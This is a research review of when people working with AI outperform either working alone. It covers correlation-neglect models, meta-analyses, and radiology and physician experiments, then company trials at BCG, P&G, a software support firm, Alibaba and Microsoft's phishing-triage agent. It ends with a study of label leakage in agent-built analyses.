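One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag it and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment that neither flag would justify alone. But if the AI's flag came from the same test result that the doctor had already considered, the chance stays near 6.5%. A doctor who treats that flag as independent confirmation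 will be far too confident. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and radiologists, among others, have made it in experiments.

In the general model, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity by averaging their own clues, drawn from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues measure ability by precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance, so more clues mean higher precision. They split the effect of AI help into the value of the new information in the AI's answer and a penalty for using that answer badly. An ideal reasoner who knew the overlap would incur no penalty and would never do worse with AI help than without it.

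For a person with correlation neglect, let *B* be the precision of what was known beforehand, *P* the person's precision, *A* the AI's, *v* the overlap, and *T* the sum B + P + A. Her expected loss with AI help is

1/T + 2vA/T²

The first term is the loss if the two sets of clues were separate. The second is the loss the overlap adds. Comparing the total loss with that of the person alone, 1/(B + P), and that of the AI alone, 1/(B + A), gives two thresholds.

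The augmentation threshold is the AI precision above which help improves on the unaided person. It simplifies to A > (2v − 1)(B + P), where A is the AI's precision and v is the share of its clues that overlap with the person's. If v is less than half, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. If v is more than half, an AI below the threshold makes the person worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice and gains little new evidence. The automation threshold is the AI precision above which the AI alone beats the assisted person. Complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, is possible only when the AI's precision is between these two thresholds.

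More overlap raises the augmentation threshold and lowers the automation threshold, which narrows the range of AI precision in which the assisted person beats both the AI and the unaided person. If prior knowledge and the person each have a precision of 1, that range is anything below 2.56 at 25% overlap and below 1.41 at 50%. It is 0.40 to 1.21 at 60% and 0.80 to 1.06 at 70%. At 75% or more there is no such range, and the better party should work alone.

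Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work, because an AI that improves by taking more clues from the same sources picks up shared and new ones in steady proportions. They conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. In their model, the automation threshold exists only because of the person's mistake, so anything that helped people recognise which part of an AI's answer was new to them would raise the threshold. The AI's precision is also limited by the sources it can access. Where much of the evidence never reaches a computer, such as what a nurse notices at the bedside, an AI may stop improving before it reaches the threshold.

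The model leaves out other things that matter in practice. It assumes that both parties process their clues perfectly, so it covers differences in information but not differences in ability like those Hemmer and colleagues produced with their images. It also assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and that her only bias is correlation neglect, so it does not cover people who ignore good advice. Amin and colleagues have not measured the overlap in any real field. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) sets out a method that could help. It uses data on decisions by people and AI systems to estimate how much information each party has that the other does not use.

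### When nobody knows how good the AI is

People often use an AI on a task for which they have no record of its accuracy. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked whether they can still use its answers safely. A rule for using the AI is safe in this sense if it never does worse on average than ignoring the AI, and sometimes does better, whatever the AI's true quality within the range the person considers possible. This standard compares the result with the person working alone, whereas complementarity also requires doing better than the AI alone.

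Byun and Wilder proved that such a rule exists if the AI's answers have some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. The rule adjusts the person's estimate slightly in the direction of the part of the AI's answer that her own view could not have predicted. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only when the AI is good enough and the person bad enough to make up for the errors they share. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation, because the case for using the AI rests on the person's weakness. A person who knew exactly how the AI's answers related to the truth would not need such strict conditions, because any new information in those answers would help her.

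To see which situation is typical, they compared people's forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions from prediction markets and statistical series, people's errors and the AI's had a correlation of 0.963. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216. Part of the correlation arises because, when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

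The rule from the worked example can be applied to these figures only approximately, because the forecasts were biased. On ForecastBench, the average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the AI, so the ratio of the AI's typical error to people's was about 0.94. The correlation is higher than that, so people's raw forecasts would get no positive weight in a combined forecast. In the survey experiments, people were better, with an average squared error of 0.0104 against the AI's 0.0285. The ratio of typical errors, about 0.60, is well above the correlation of 0.216, so including the AI's forecasts could still help.

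Byun and Wilder tried to change the pattern by giving the models different instructions, such as to reason against the obvious view or to look for what people would miss. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation (−0.338). Using the safe rule in that case reduced the error of people's forecasts by about 6%, after a statistical correction for their biases. On ForecastBench the gain was less than 1% under every instruction. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but greater accuracy alone would not fix the problem if they still made their remaining errors in the same cases as people. Byun and Wilder suggest training models directly to supply what people lack, as Hemmer and colleagues did on a small scale with their images.

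### Can anyone know about complementarity in advance?

All of these calculations require the correct answers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats this as a serious objection to making complementarity the goal of collaboration. A doctor deciding about a patient cannot observe whether she and the AI together are outperforming either alone, because nobody has confirmed the diagnosis yet. If the correct answer were available, she would not need the AI. Researchers therefore establish complementarity for a set of past cases, and the doctor cannot use it directly to decide whether to trust herself or the AI on this one.

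They add that the standard is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor AI can meet it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of patients. The definition ignores effort too, so it counts a tiny gain that takes hours of extra work as a success.

Ferrario and colleagues base their reply on reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They treat the person, the AI and a fixed procedure for working together as a single process for forming beliefs. A history of complementarity is then evidence that the process is reliable, and it gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept its next result. A process can be reliable without complementarity, however. If the AI were perfect, no team could beat it, but a doctor who simply accepted its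 answers would be reliable. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability, because a team can outperform two weak members and still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want to weigh it together with other evidence, such as testing under realistic conditions, staff training and monitoring for errors. In their example of a forensic laboratory that compares voice recordings, the examiner and the software usually agree, and every extra check delays other cases. The laboratory's reliability comes mostly from peer review and from using the software only on the kinds of recordings for which it has been tested.

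The reply works to the extent that the process stays the same. Ferrario and colleagues accept that past evidence becomes weaker when the AI is updated, the cases change or people's skills change. This limitation matters when AI models improve within months, because a firm may replace the model before it has collected enough results to judge the team. The theory offers some help, because a firm can often see in advance what its staff know that the AI does not. In the house-price experiment, it was clear before the first estimate that the participants had a photograph and the AI had none.

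Judgement calls have no correct answer against which to calculate a loss, so neither the past record nor the theory applies to them. The other evidence Ferrario and colleagues list, such as training and review by colleagues, can still give reasons to accept such a decision.

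## Do people working with AI outperform both in experiments?

People who work with AI usually do better than people who work without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. This finding comes from hundreds of experiments that measured performance in different units, such as the share of correct answers or the time a task took, so researchers convert the results to a common scale before pooling them.

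Hedges' *g* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores and slightly reduced to correct for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When researchers compare a human–AI team with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone, a negative *g* means the team did worse.

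### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, nearly all with non-generative AI. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). If only measured performance mattered, an organisation would on average have done better to give the work to whichever was better at it.

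The result depended heavily on who was stronger. The team beat both when the person alone outperformed the AI alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, which is close to chance. Together they reached 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the team 90%.

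In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, while people who are poor at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. The bird and hotel results fit this explanation, but no experiment in the review was designed to test it.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but, with only 34 effect sizes, not significantly different from zero. It was still significantly higher than the estimate for decisions. Creating a document usually includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, so the work divides more naturally. Only three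 of the experiments had assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

### Generative AI, reviewed by AI agents

Most of those systems are now obsolete, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI only. They had AI agents carry it out so that it could update itself as new studies appeared.

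The researchers decided in advance to include only peer-reviewed papers that reported an original experiment comparing people working with generative AI to people working alone. The agents started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews. They then followed citations in both directions from every paper they accepted, which produced 15,495 records. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, running GPT-6 Astra, read the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers from them. The results below are from the run of October 26, 2026.

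| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over the unaided person (*g*) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes for that comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against the better party alone (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes for that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two reviews share almost no studies but agree on both findings. The 2026 estimate is more negative, but its confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so it does not show that teams have got worse. It also depends partly on a few extreme experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outlying experiments out of 54, the estimate moved to −0.20, still significantly below zero. A small part of any such deficit is an artefact, because the better of two measured averages tends to be inflated by chance.

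The relative strength of the person and the AI again mattered most. People gained a lot from AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. This weakens the most encouraging result of the 2024 review, which found a solid advantage for people working with AI when the person was the stronger of the two. In those cases, beating the unaided person also means beating the AI alone, which is complementarity. With generative AI, that advantage is no longer large.

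When the person and the AI handled different subtasks, their combined performance improved more on that of the unaided person and compared more favourably with the better of the two working alone. This applies the routing approach from the theory of complementarity to parts of a task instead of whole cases. Paid online participants gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments that rely on them may understate the benefit to professionals. The gain over the unaided person was also larger when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the 2024 review had found no such effect.

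Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory. They tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The features also overlap. For example, if researchers mostly divide the work in tasks that split easily, the task may explain the result better than dividing the work does.

The headline figures have limits too. Fewer than one in ten effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that measured it may differ from the rest. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the unaided person, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so 0.53 may be too high. More than 90% of the variation between results was real and not sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably missing.

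Using agents adds another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, and an auditing agent running Claude Fable 5.1, from a different company than the other models, checked another 30. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check and note that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

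### Why radiologists did not gain from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates what goes wrong inside a human–AI team, which averages do not explain. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients on an interface much like the one they use at work. For each patient, they estimated the probability that a condition was present and recommended whether to follow it up. They were given an AI's predictions for some readings, the patient's clinical history for others, and both or neither for the rest. The AI had been trained only on X-rays and did not use the histories.

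A patient's history can change a diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The radiologists therefore had the kind of private information that makes complementarity possible. The researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

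The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their error did not fall and they took slightly longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

The average was flat because two effects cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when it confidently ruled out a condition, but made them do worse when it was uncertain. An ideal reasoner never does worse with extra information, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions badly.

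To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues modelled the way radiologists changed their minds. Beliefs are easiest to follow as odds, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the AI's prediction is eight times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. An ideal reasoner multiplies the odds by eight and gets 8 to 4, or 67%. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, to which the model adds two weights:

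log odds with AI = *b* × (log of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds without AI)

For the ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the example, a radiologist with these weights would move only from 20% to about 34%. Lack of instruction does not seem to explain this, since the radiologists had seen the AI's record and 50 worked examples, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

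But under-reliance alone could not have made the radiologists worse, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

That mistake can lead a radiologist to change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, the prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the X-ray shows a shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 60%, then something else in the image must have counted against the condition. A radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account should lower her estimate, but she will raise it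 if she forgets the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. They estimate that ignoring the overlap pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

The model that included both mistakes fitted the radiologists' readings far better than versions without the second. However, the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and the weights describe the radiologists as a group. Individuals varied, and 48% did better with the AI than without it.

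### Which cases should go to whom?

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray. Their policy used the AI's prediction to assign each one to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and repeated the calculation for different costs of a missed diagnosis.

Under the policy, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. As that cost rose, the policy brought in radiologists for the cases where the AI was uncertain, up to 51% of them. The radiologist would decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction, so very few cases went to a radiologist with AI help. At its most accurate, the policy made better decisions than radiologists reading every case, and saved $4.90 of their time per patient. The researchers conclude that radiologists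 should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

This advice would change if people stopped making these mistakes. When the researchers replaced the real radiologists with ideal reasoners, the policy gave many more cases to a person with AI help. They suggest that training or experience might correct the mistakes, but they did not test either. They also did not try the policy on radiologists at work, who might read differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases.

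The AI in this experiment is an image classifier published in 2019 that gives only a probability. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the conclusion holds for generative AI, which can discuss a case and point to its evidence.

### Helping people where the AI is unsure

If a radiologist adds most where the AI is uncertain, a firm might send people only those cases and give them better help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The 1,886 questions came from nine existing tests of knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception.

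Excluding one test that the AI had almost mastered, the AI answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the majority answer of several people was correct on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The best routing rule, which used each party's confidence, gained 0.4 points. Confidence was a poor guide because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

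Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

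People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right and could have corrected the first. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut without checking it. The sample was small, so a real benefit on the questions the AI got wrong may have gone undetected, but those were the questions on which people needed to outdo the AI.

The team also tried dividing the work between AI and people. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, passed roughly a fifth of the subtasks to people, and then assembled a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on fact-checking, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, a subject the participants were unlikely to know. Accuracy on deception did not improve. For a conversation in which an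 AI gardening adviser might be hiding something, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously.

These results suggest that the benefit of dividing work found in AutoAnalysis depends on somebody splitting the task correctly and giving each part to a person or AI able to do it. The participants were not specialists, and the researchers tested only one, fairly small model, so results could differ for experts working with a stronger AI.

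### Physicians with language models

An early experiment in medicine suggested that access to a strong model does not guarantee better performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or alongside GPT-4. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, expert raters gave a median score of 76% to physicians with GPT-4 and 74% to those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

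Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations. The last two resemble the radiologists' under-reliance, but poor prompting would mean that the physicians never received the good advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* addressed both possibilities by redesigning the exchange. The study used a custom version of GPT-4 that made an assessment separately from the clinician, then wrote a synthesis showing where the two agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who gave their opinion before the AI scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted group's score was statistically different from the AI's alone. The redesign therefore closed most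 of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but it did not produce complementarity.

Physicians have also scored higher with AI on questions with no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to test and treat patients in five written cases, weighing risks against each other. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without. A panel of experts had agreed on the marking scheme, so on judgement calls like these a higher score means closer agreement with the panel, and a physician could lose marks for a defensible choice the panel had not foreseen.

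Later studies of diagnosis found different effects on accuracy. According to MedPage Today (2026), physicians who used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the European Union, diagnosed rheumatic diseases faster than colleagues without it, but no more accurately. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger gain in accuracy among 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two trials used different cases and tools, but the difference in their results fits the pooled evidence that people gain most when the AI has much more knowledge than they do.

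Even specialists can be in that position with rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians improved from 59% to 83% and less senior ones from 42% to 69%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from considering each case twice.

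AI advice can raise average accuracy and still cause new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each of 16 questions unaided, then saw a model's answer with the documents it cited and could change their own. By comparing the physicians' two answers, the researchers could separate the mistakes the model corrected from those it caused. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. Nobody told them during the study whether a recommendation was correct, so they had no chance to learn when to doubt the model.

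Written cases also leave out what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. About half of the officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures in either group, even a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. No clinic let the model treat patients alone, so the trial only compares officers who had AI with officers who did not.

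## What have trials inside companies found?

Like the Kenyan trial, most trials inside companies do not measure how well the AI performs alone, so they can show a gain over the unaided person but not complementarity. Their strength is that participants do familiar work, often for their own employer, and researchers can see effects on customers and colleagues that a test with written cases would miss.

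In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the AI. In a staggered trial, the firm introduces the AI to different staff at different times, and researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. Staggered trials give weaker evidence because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first.

### Consultants on both sides of GPT-4's limits

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Organization Science* published the study in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the boundary between tasks the AI does well and tasks it does badly. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

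Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of them did 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well. The tasks were all part of developing a new shoe for a neglected market, and included proposing ideas, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. According to the 2023 working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders scored more than 40% higher.

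The other half worked on one problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to.

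Consultants did worse with the AI on a problem that most of them could solve without it. The trial does not show how often this happens in consulting, because the researchers looked for a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong.

On the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI improved on that score by 43%, while those who had scored above average improved by 17%. Part of this difference would appear even without AI, because people who do badly once through bad luck tend to do better the next time.

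### How a support tool passed on experienced colleagues' practices

The clearest evidence that AI can spread know-how within a firm comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support staff at a large company that sells business software. In stages, the company introduced a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. It followed each customer conversation and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. About 1,300 of the staff received it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*.

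Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30% more. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

This is because the assistant's developers trained it on the company's past conversations, using information about which ones had ended well. A model trained this way picks up the patterns that distinguish good conversations from bad ones, such as what to ask first or how to calm an angry customer, although nobody has written them down. When a newcomer faces a similar problem, the assistant suggests a reply like the one a skilled colleague would give.

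Several findings fit this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that staff who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. They also found suggestive evidence that the language of less skilled staff became more like that of their skilled colleagues. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which staff had seldom met but for which the assistant still had enough examples. Where it had too few, it might offer no suggestion. The best staff had little to learn from a tool that drew on conversations like their own, yet they followed its suggestions more and more over time, which slightly lowered the quality of their work.

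Jarrahi and colleagues had treated this kind of transfer as something only people could do. It resembles Nonaka's socialisation, except that the master is absent. The study does not settle the matter, because it compares newcomers with and without the assistant and has no group that learned beside an expert. The assistant also showed newcomers replies that tended to work, but not why they worked. Staff kept some of their gains when the software failed and suggestions stopped, so they had learned something from it, though this does not show how long such learning lasts.

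Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the groups might have differed in other ways. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later trial that avoids this weakness. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly assigned its chat staff to work with or without an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Staff with the assistant identified problems faster and finished chats sooner, and their customers gave higher ratings. Staff with lower earlier ratings improved more and accounted for most of the time saved. The pattern from the American company therefore also appeared under random assignment, in another country and with a different tool.

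### One person with AI or two people without it

Dell'Acqua and several colleagues from the consulting trial then studied work that firms usually give to teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, the employees developed ideas for new products, packaging or advertising for their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Half of each group used an assistant that ran on GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o. Human experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

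Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people alone with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the average by only about 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that most of a lone person's gain came from the AI substituting for a colleague, but they treat this as a rough estimate.

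Pairs with AI may still have an advantage in producing the best proposals. About 15% of their proposals were in the top 10% of all proposals, compared with 5.8% of proposals from people working alone without AI. However, pairs with AI did not differ significantly from pairs without AI on this measure.

AI also reduced the divide between specialisms. People from research and development who worked without it proposed more technical ideas, and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared among those who used AI, and their balanced proposals scored no worse. Pairs without AI tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals, probably because one partner dominated, while the proposals of pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two. Unlike Marcia Blenko, who called her fellow partners, specialists using AI got some of the other department's knowledge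 without talking to anyone in it.

If AI draws different specialists towards the same ideas, a firm may lose the variety that makes it worth consulting more than one of them. The researchers found no change in the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas, but that gap could stay the same even if different people's lists of ideas had become more alike.

In the same workshop, each participant or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random choice would have given 20%. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because all their ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that the AI's praise may have made people less critical, or that people understand ideas less well when they did not produce them. They did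 not test either explanation.

Participants with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety than people working alone without it, but they were less likely to expect their work to rank in the top tenth. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. A comparison with proposals written by AI alone would therefore have been useful, but the trial didn't include one. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, where some of the researchers work, and had earlier paid one of them as a consultant. The researchers say they kept full independence.

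### Microsoft's test of its own phishing agent

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Large companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and security analysts sort the reports, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that does this sorting. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Bono works for Microsoft, which benefits from favourable results, and the emails came from its own employees.

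Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had produced it. The third group made it possible to separate the effect of the ordering from that of the verdicts. The analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate.

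The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes the product's rule that nobody reads an email the agent considers harmless. In the experiment, the analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how productive they would have been had they read only the flagged ones. Fewer than 12% of reported emails were malicious, so the rule removes most of the work. He estimates that this automation accounts for 83% of the gain, and that seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons accounts for the other 17%.

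The 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no errors. It made none on the 93 emails in the test, but Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples put both its precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct) and its recall (the share of malicious emails that it catches) closer to 80%. With both at 80%, the gain falls to 5-fold. If 20% of emails are also malicious, it falls to 3.1-fold.

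Bono gave some emails the wrong verdict and a plausible reason for it, to see how analysts would react to mistakes. The table shows the share of analysts who judged each kind of email correctly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless, and correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 54% | 83% |

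Analysts took care over emails that the agent had flagged. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. They misjudged the harmless emails it had flagged slightly more often than the control group (54% against 48%), but the difference could easily be chance. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, nearly half of them missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts who had no agent. They had been told that 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, so they had good reason to check those emails less closely.

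Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless, because they will probably agree with it anyway. This rule saves a great deal of time, but his figures suggest that it may let through more attacks. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the company stops about 70%. If analysts also read the remaining emails and spot 54% of the attacks the agent missed, it stops about 81%. Analysts without the agent stopped 79%. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the cost of a successful attack. Bono found no significant difference in recall between the rule and unaided analysts, but a sample of this size could miss a moderate one.

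Unlike most company trials, this one includes enough information to compare the pair with the AI alone. Bono reports F1, a combined score for precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. Unaided analysts scored 0.53. With an 80% agent, analysts following the rule scored 0.77, and the agent alone would have scored 0.80. The analysts removed some false alarms but also rejected some correct warnings. On the original emails, the agent was always right, so analysts could not improve its score, and they lowered it. The gain over the unaided person was large, but there was no complementarity by this measure.

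### Twenty professionals and a missing column

An expert can eventually find out whether a suspected phishing email is malicious, but much knowledge work has no such check. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to work on an open-ended task with an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while thinking aloud. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft.

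The task came from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute, such as treating people with certain working patterns as likely leavers, and explain what results based on it could prove.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it defined likely leavers using certain columns, such as working hours, and then used the same columns to predict who they were. Data scientists call this mistake label leakage. The model's reported accuracy was 90% or more, but it had only reproduced the agent's definition. The finished document looks correct unless the reader checks how the agent constructed the label.

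Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of those 11 rated their own data-science skills as expert. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

Six of the 12 novices produced a complete working analysis, compared with two of the eight experts. But the experts understood their work better. When the researchers asked participants afterwards how their own models worked, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. One designer copied the instructions into the agent, asked it whether the result met the requirements, and submitted a complete analysis that he could not explain. An expert data scientist understood everything but completed only an eighth of the task.

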